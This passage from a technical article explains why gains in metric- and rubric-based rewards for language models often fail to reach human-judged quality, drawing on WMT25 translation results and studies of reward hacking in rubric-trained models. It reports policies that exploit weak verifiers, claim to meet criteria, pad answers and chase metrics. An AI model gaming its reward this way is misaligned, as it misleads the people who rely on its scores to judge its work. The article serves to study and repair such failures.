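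Some of that inflation could be real improvement, since chrF penalises good translations that use different words from the reference. Human ratings from a 2024 contest showed the same distortion in COMET's scores for a system that used COMET to select its translations. The researchers did not check a system tuned with a related metric against human ratings, so there is weaker evidence that interference spreads to related metrics than that it occurs at all.

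AI judges have the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, using Prometheus 2 to select translations raised their average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. For each of three metrics, Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples that the metric selected from a pool of 10 million. On each metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on that metric's selection. But the model trained on CometKiwi's selection beat one trained on a random sample on every metric, including chrF. Filtering therefore probably helped, though the results can't show which filter was best.

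The MINTADJUST correction estimates what the inflated metric would have been without interference. A statistical model, trained on translations by systems that did not use COMET, learns to predict COMET scores from the other metrics. For the tuned system, the prediction then replaces the actual COMET score. As a simplified, invented example, suppose COMET normally equals 60 plus half the average of the other metrics. If the tuned system averages 50 on those metrics, its predicted COMET score is 85. An actual score of 88 would then contain about three points of inflation.

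On the 2024 contest data, the correction helped only a little. Over all comparisons that involved the tuned system, MINTADJUST's agreement with the human ranking was 0.828 (1 is perfect), the same as uncorrected COMET's. Against the strongest rivals, it was 0.685, compared with 0.678 for COMET and 0.648 for an average of four other metrics. A version with different inputs reached 0.866 over all comparisons, but it was the best of many variants. The method also relies on the other metrics being less inflated than COMET, so it would not correct an error that all the metrics share.

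### When optimising a metric did help

Optimising a metric can still produce real gains. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models write up to 1,024 translations of each text and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. They then evaluated the selected translations with other metrics and had four bilingual people rate 50 passages translated from English into Japanese from 0 to 100.

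| Model size | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

A professional reference translation received a rating of 73.5. The human ratings rose with each increase in the number of candidates, but chrF++ (a version of chrF) and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, peaked at about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, so anyone relying on those two metrics would have stopped too soon.

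In translation into Icelandic, which the models handled less well, BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for all but the largest model while the neural metrics kept rising. This time the older metrics were probably right, because Tan and colleagues found that many of the selected translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, which the neural metrics did not penalise. A disagreement between metrics can show where to look, but to find out which metric is wrong, the developer has to read the outputs or ask people to judge them.

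Tan and colleagues also reproduced a reinforcement learning method that used a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. For translation into Chinese, the 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored lower than the ordinary model on all five evaluation metrics. Adding BLEU to the reward raised BLEU from 22.9 to 34.3, above the ordinary model's 30.4, but BLEU was no longer an independent check because the model had been trained to increase it. Of the three neural metrics that neither reward included, the model trained with the combined reward scored higher than the ordinary model on one, the same on another and lower on the third. Nobody collected human ratings of these models, so it is unclear whether the combined reward improved the translations.

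### The WMT25 translation contest

The clearest public case of a combined score failing to carry over comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) first ranked 60 systems automatically by rescaling five metrics and averaging them with equal weights. They then chose about 18 systems for human evaluation in each of 16 language pairs. In most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and scored it from 0 to 100.

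One entrant, Shy-hunyuan-MT, was a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, trained it with GRPO on the reward

$$R = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{XCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek},$$

where the last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The system came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated pair except English to Bhojpuri. The table gives its human results. A range of ranks means that the evaluation could not clearly separate neighbouring entrants, and human translations count as an entrant in nearly every pair.

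| Language pair | Human rank | Human score | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English→Korean | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| English→Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English→Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English→Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English→Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Japanese→Chinese | 3–7 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| English→Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
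| Czech→German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English→Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English→Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English→Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| English→Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English→Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

The two pairs with negative scores used a protocol that only deducts points for errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 pairs.

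Kocmi and colleagues describe Shy-hunyuan-MT's performance as considerably lower than that of the top systems, which is true on average but not in a typical language pair. Over the 14 pairs with scores out of 100, the average gap between it and the best other system was about 15 points, but the median was only about 3. Two pairs account for most of the average, and in one of them, Bhojpuri, the system had not come first in the automatic ranking either.

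The reward and the automatic ranking overlapped heavily. Tencent Hunyuan's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that used XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the ranking's XCOMET-XL. It also describes a DeepSeek judge with instructions adapted from GEMBA, the prompting method behind two of the ranking's other metrics, and says that CometKiwi was used to filter training data. Only MetricX, the fifth metric, was not closely related to anything in the reported training process. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain the difference between the rankings. They found similar drops for other systems, some of which had used metrics in training or selection.

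The scores for Egyptian Arabic show how averaging can hide a serious problem. Higher is better in every column.

| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

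The three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT far ahead. The two AI judges, whose instructions named the target language, put it slightly behind, but the average still put it ahead. The human score is most likely due to the system writing Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. This was a common failure among the entrants, and most quality metrics cannot detect it. Even the AI judges scored the system about as high as the professional reference translation, which people rated at 78.5.

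The AI judges were not reliably better than the trained metrics. In translation into Czech, they ranked Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, as people did. But they also ranked GPT-4.1 slightly above Shy-hunyuan-MT, while people rated GPT-4.1 six points lower.

The contest shows only that the system ranked first by automatic metrics did not rank first with people, not that the reward training harmed the model. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in ten language pairs among constrained entrants, which had to have fewer than 20 billion parameters and publish their weights. In Russian, people rated its translations almost ten points above the professional ones. The reward may have made the translations much better, slightly better or worse, but Zheng and colleagues report only automatic scores, and nobody published human ratings of the model from before the reward training.

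Another entrant, CommandA-WMT, allows a closer approximation to a before-and-after comparison. Its developers started from Command A, a general-purpose model that the organisers also entered, and added preference training, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. Annotators rated both versions in eight language pairs. In the automatic ranking, 1 is the best possible score.

| Language pair | Automatic ranking score | Human score |
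|---|---|---|
| English→Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English→Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English→Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English→Korean | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| English→Maasai | 7.9 → 6.4 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| Czech→German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

The automatic ranking improved in all eight pairs. The human score improved in six, though two of those gains were tiny, and it fell by more than half in Egyptian Arabic. Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of optimising metrics. It does suggest that a gain can carry over in most settings but fail badly in one, which an average over languages would hide.

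The human scores have weaknesses too. On a task that every annotator for a language completed, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. The Arabic failure is therefore more certain than the low rank in Japanese. For Serbian, a researcher re-annotated 40 documents because some original annotators had marked every word as an error when a system used the Latin alphabet. Gemini stayed first and Shy-hunyuan-MT stayed close behind, but two other leading systems looked weaker than before. The researcher also marked unusually natural phrasing, which the official protocol did not reward. The system with the most such phrasing had finished in the middle of the official ranking.

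The organisers had warned participants about the automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, wrote that some entrants had optimised the very metrics it used and that human results would replace it. Tencent's technical report nevertheless advertises first place in 30 of 31 language pairs, a figure that matches the automatic ranking. (Zheng and colleagues even write that the system was first in all 31, though their own table shows otherwise for Bhojpuri.)

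For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) stopped publishing preliminary automatic rankings and planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the resulting data contain 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems.

### Judging a combined score over many runs

A team that reuses a combined score across many training runs also wants to know whether it can trust the next gain without repeating the full test. Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that stand in for slow outcomes such as survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Individual-level evidence shows that patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the final outcome. Trial-level evidence shows that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also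 have a larger effect on the final outcome.

A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how a treatment will affect their outcomes. In some breast cancer patients, drug treatment before surgery removes all detectable signs of the tumour. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this response had less than half the risk of relapse, death or a similar event compared with those without it (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the share of patients with this response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. Patients with milder disease may do better on both measures whatever the treatment, which creates a correlation across patients that is weak evidence about the treatment's effect. A treatment can also affect survival in ways that the surrogate does not capture, for example through toxic side effects.

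The most extreme case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcomes worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug suppressed the irregular heartbeats, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of dying of heart problems.

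In model training, individual answers take the place of patients and training runs take the place of trials. The correlation between the combined score and human ratings of individual answers is individual-level evidence. For trial-level evidence, the team fits a line to the changes in past runs:

$$\Delta H_j = a + b\,\Delta R_j + \text{error},$$

where $\Delta R_j$ is the change in the combined score in run $j$ and $\Delta H_j$ the change in the human rating. The earlier regression on past runs chose weights for separate metrics, whereas this one tests a combined score whose weights are already fixed. In the next invented example, a team calculates two candidate combined scores for six past runs. All changes are in standard deviations.

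| Run | Human rating | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | +0.2 | +1.8 | +0.3 |

Suppose score B is a better guide than score A to whether a run improved the policy, even though it tracks human ratings of individual answers less closely. Over the six runs, changes in B explain 92% of the variation in the human gains, while changes in A explain 15%, with a slightly negative slope. But A correlates with human ratings of individual answers at 0.6 and B at 0.4, so a team with only that evidence would choose A.

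The same line shows how large a gain in the score must be to predict a real improvement. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* describes the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which doctors can assume a real benefit. For score B, the fitted line is $\Delta H = -0.03 + 0.51\,\Delta R$. With only six runs, the 95% prediction interval for the next run is wide, and it lies above zero only when B rises by at least 0.41 standard deviations. For smaller gains, the team should go back to human ratings. For score A, no gain within the observed range is large enough.

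Health agencies rank the evidence for a surrogate in a similar way. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted framework with three levels of evidence. The weakest is a plausible biological mechanism, the next is a correlation across individuals, and the strongest is an association between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* advises researchers to validate a surrogate before using it. In translation research, WMT (2026) ranks metrics by how well they match human scores, both for single passages and for whole test sets. But these rankings come mostly from comparing different systems, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when one system trains on the metric.

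Even strong trial-level evidence can go out of date. In ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer cited by Buyse and colleagues, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may have weakened the link. A new base model, training algorithm or set of prompts could similarly weaken the link between a combined score and what was wanted, so a team that relies on such a score should keep having people rate some of its runs and refit the line when any of these changes.

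## Finding out why a gain did not carry over

When the combined score rises but the intended property does not improve, the developer needs to find out which part of the reward failed, because each fault needs a different repair. Models trained on rubrics are good for learning how to do this, because their reward is made up of many small verdicts that people can read and check one at a time.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

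A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets. If $g_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns the points for each criterion by avoiding the fault. In this invented example, a parent asks about a baby's fever.

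| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gives the temperature that counts as a fever | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to measure it | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | No | No |

Answer A earns (5 + 4)/14 = 0.64, and answer B earns (3 + 2 + 4)/14, also 0.64, although B leaves out the most important advice. A gain can therefore fail to carry over because of how the criteria are summed. It can also fail because the verifier credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the list leaves out something that matters.

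### The Scale AI experiment

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to separate verifier errors from gaps in the rubric. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which were used in training.

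The reference judges first marked the policy's answers with the same rubrics as the verifier, so any difference between their scores and the verifier's must come from the marking. Later they compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric. If the judges prefer one model when they use the rubric and the other when they don't, the rubric is probably missing something.

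### When the verifier is wrong

To follow verifier errors during training, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w_k N_k J_k}{\sum w_k N_k}.$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it. If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject only the first, the rate is 50%.

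| | Medicine, weak | Medicine, strong | Science, weak | Science, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21% | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1× | 2.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |

The exploitation rate climbed with the weak verifier but showed no upward trend with the strong one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also had their exploitation rates rise by about 25 points under the weak medical verifier.

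The exploitation rate can rise without any new exploitation. If a verifier's verdicts change back and forth between checkpoints, the same false credit counts as new several times, and it makes up a larger share as the policy makes fewer real improvements. But the other scores support the researchers' interpretation. In the weak medical run, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled while the verifier's score kept rising. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result.

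| Training step | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak run peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The strong run improved until step 350 and then levelled off.

An ordinary accuracy test would have given little sign of this. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 against medical experts' labels, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2. These are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to recognising passes and fails. Over the four runs, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one. The reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same medical test, similar to the strong verifier, so some of the errors they found in its marking may be their own.

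Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 incorrect credits into three types. An answer meets one of their criteria if it states that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in the table are invented.

| Verifier's mistake | Share of cases | Answer it might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
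| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common because the blood is diluted." |
| Accepts the right topic or a related idea | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the blood in many ways." |

The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers. Language models described and classified the cases, so the categories are approximate. A developer could have the verifier check each part of a compound criterion separately and award the points only if every part passes.

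Some exploits are cruder, such as answers that simply claim to meet the criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a teacher's answers and then on rubric rewards. By the end, simple phrase matching flagged such claims and similar language in 75.2% of its answers to science questions. When the researchers told the verifier not to accept these claims as evidence and had it mark the answers again, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Instead of training on a teacher's answers, another model had first written its own while a teacher that could see the rubric guided each word. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and its score barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889. The starting policy therefore affects which exploits a model learns.

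### A stopping signal from the policy

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers per prompt. They then measured how likely the policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big],$$

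where $\ell$ is the log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. If the answers average −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, then $\Delta = -0.4$. As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

Within each of the four runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the reference judges' score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifiers, $\Delta$ peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the verifier's own score peaked at or near the end. At three model sizes, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak, so using $\Delta$ to decide when to stop helped only a little on this measure.

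The signal can't show whether a rubric is incomplete, because it measures progress towards answers written for that rubric. Under the strong verifiers, the signal improved until the end of training, even though judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### When the rubric is incomplete

In the strong-verifier medical run, the reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

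| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger verifier reduced the damage but did not remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

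The researchers suspect that the gain did not carry over because of what the rubrics contained. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

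This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric, and each configuration had only one training run. The rubric-free judges also had instructions that favoured short answers. They had to base the correctness rating on the number of false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Answers that met more presence criteria did contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. Part of the fall in correctness may therefore come from answers that make more claims at the same level of accuracy.

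Model judges that work without a rubric can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a rubric-trained science model with the same model before that training. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the earlier version in 90.3% of the comparisons, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. In medicine, both judges preferred the earlier version, as in the Scale AI study. A developer whose judge prefers the model from before rubric training should have people compare some of the answers before rewriting the rubric.

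### When the sum is at fault

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the medical failure to combining the criteria in a weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each example's own criteria, and appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

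They then changed the rule while keeping every criterion word for word. They divided each rubric into two to five groups and paid for a group only if the answer met everything in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j W_j \prod_{k\in j} q_k}{\sum_j W_j},$$

where $q_k$ is 1 if the answer meets a desired criterion or avoids a fault, and $W_j$ is the total weight of group $j$. In the fever example, we can put urgent care and aspirin in one group and the two criteria about temperature in another. Answer A then earns 9/14 = 0.64 and answer B only 5/14 = 0.36.

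| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A failure clause is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's points whatever else the answer contains. Changing the rule recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, so the old rule can't explain the whole loss. The groups' points are still added together, so a policy can still gain by writing more. Missing criteria could explain some of the remaining loss. The figures are averages over three training runs, but a language model graded the answers.

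The study also includes a low-effort test to run before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
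| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so smaller changes are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, removing an answer's key advice and naming one more item could raise its reward. Even with failure clauses, those two edits together leave the reward roughly unchanged. Any developer with a rubric and a verifier can run this test in an afternoon, without a reference judge.

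Another way to check a diagnosis is to introduce the fault deliberately. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the verifier a known bias, so they can see when the policy begins to exploit it and whether a detector detects the exploitation.

### Repairs for an exploitable verifier

The most direct way to reduce verifier errors is to use a stronger verifier, but running one on every training answer may take too much compute. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the less compute-intensive verifier and makes its mistakes harder to exploit. At each training step, the method removes a random part of the rubric and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock phrase that satisfies the "well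 organised" criterion then earns reward only on the steps that include it.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to grade answers to prompts from other datasets. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
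| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. A developer who can use a strong judge to find the peak would get most of the benefit by stopping there. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical score late in training slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

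Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the late scores by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Nearly all these results come from single runs. Claude also marked with rubrics, so the study can't show whether dropout protects qualities that rubrics omit.

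### Repairs for an unbalanced or incomplete rubric

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total reward rose, scores for communication style stagnated, and scores on criteria that asked for conciseness fell. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria had dominated the total.

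Their first repair compares answers on each dimension separately, by scoring each dimension on its own and applying GDPO's within-prompt normalisation, then averages the results. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores over steps 400 to 600. Arena-Hard tests chat, ResearchQA tests long scientific answers, and GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
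|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Competition within dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The GPQA result is the most independent of these, because its questions have right answers and need no judge. But GPQA has only 198 questions, so a single checkpoint's score has a margin of error of about 7 points. In medicine, where the rubric's weights were already more balanced, the method did about as well as dropout.

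Changing the weights alone has worked badly. Averaging the dimensions without normalising them lowered the Arena-Hard score to 64.8. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most. Its late medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 with no repair. The reweighted rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did no better than the original.

Balancing can't restore a quality that the rubric never mentions. For that, Xia and colleagues add a reward model trained on general human preferences, but only the part of its score that the rubric dimensions don't predict. On Arena-Hard, this reached 79.6, compared with 77.1 for the preference model alone and 78.1 for a plain sum of the two rewards. Most of the gain over the rubric therefore came from the preference model itself. The subtraction also carries the risk described earlier for whitening.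 With one rubric dimension that correlates with the preference score at $\rho$, the dimension's net weight is

$$1 - \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

which becomes negative once $\rho$ exceeds 0.71. Xia and colleagues tested this repair only on chat.

Developers can also write criteria against known faults. Yang and colleagues mention RIFL, a method that adds a fixed set of such criteria to every rubric. The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are similar. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, but a difference that small could be noise between runs. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing negative criteria but didn't test them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing defects in the rubric before training instead.

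Fixed criteria can't cover every habit a policy picks up. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. The method did up to 8 percentage points better than human-written rubrics alone on three benchmarks.

*RARE* (2026) reports a human test of a similar method. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of video scripts without knowing which model wrote each script. By majority vote, they preferred the model trained on evolving rubrics in 38 pairs and the one trained on fixed rubrics in 13, with nine ties or unresolved cases. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives the evolving-rubric model a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. The test compared two trained models, so it doesn't show how much either improved on the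 untrained one.

| Fault | Repair | Human comparison of the resulting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier credits unmet criteria | Stronger verifier | None |
| Policy exploits fixed criteria | Rubric Dropout | None |
| Easy criteria outweigh essential ones | Grouped criteria, failure clauses | None |
| Some dimensions dominate | Competition within dimensions | None |
| Rubric omits a quality | Unpredicted part of a preference score | None |
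| Rubric goes out of date | Criteria that change during training | Yes, in *RARE* |

### When experts preferred the trained model

Rubric training has also produced gains that experts could see. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. A frozen copy of the original model served as the verifier, and the reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words or did not follow the required format.

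The researchers then recruited 25 machine learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgements, and when all three agreed, it won 31 to 2. The trained model's plans scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, up from 7.31 for the untrained model's.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
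|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

Goel and colleagues' verifier doesn't explain the success. A model of the same family and size was the worst candidate Mahmoud and colleagues considered, wrongly crediting 37.1% of medical criteria. Goel and colleagues made their verifier stricter by telling it to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it.

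They also applied seven general guidelines to every criterion, such as having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. A plan earned a point only if the relevant part broke none of them. In tests with a smaller policy, marked by Claude Sonnet 4, plans met 29.7% of criteria with the full method, 19.8% without the guidelines and 20.9% without the criteria specific to each goal. The guidelines work like failure clauses, so a plan can't earn points just by mentioning the right things.

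The word limit stopped the policy from earning points with ever longer plans. It probably wasn't enough by itself, since shorter answers barely helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Goel and colleagues also watched for over-optimisation. The verifier's score kept rising throughout training, but Claude's score stopped following it after about step 120, so they chose the checkpoint at step 100. In the medical experiment, by contrast, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. (The training settings differed, so the step counts are only roughly comparable.)

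The task may matter as much as the method. A research plan has to meet many requirements (the experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan), while a worried parent needs one correct decision, stated clearly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same weighted sum that made medical answers worse improved creative and practical writing, and both rubric-free judges strongly preferred the trained writing model. Nobody has repeated the expert study with one of these differences removed, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

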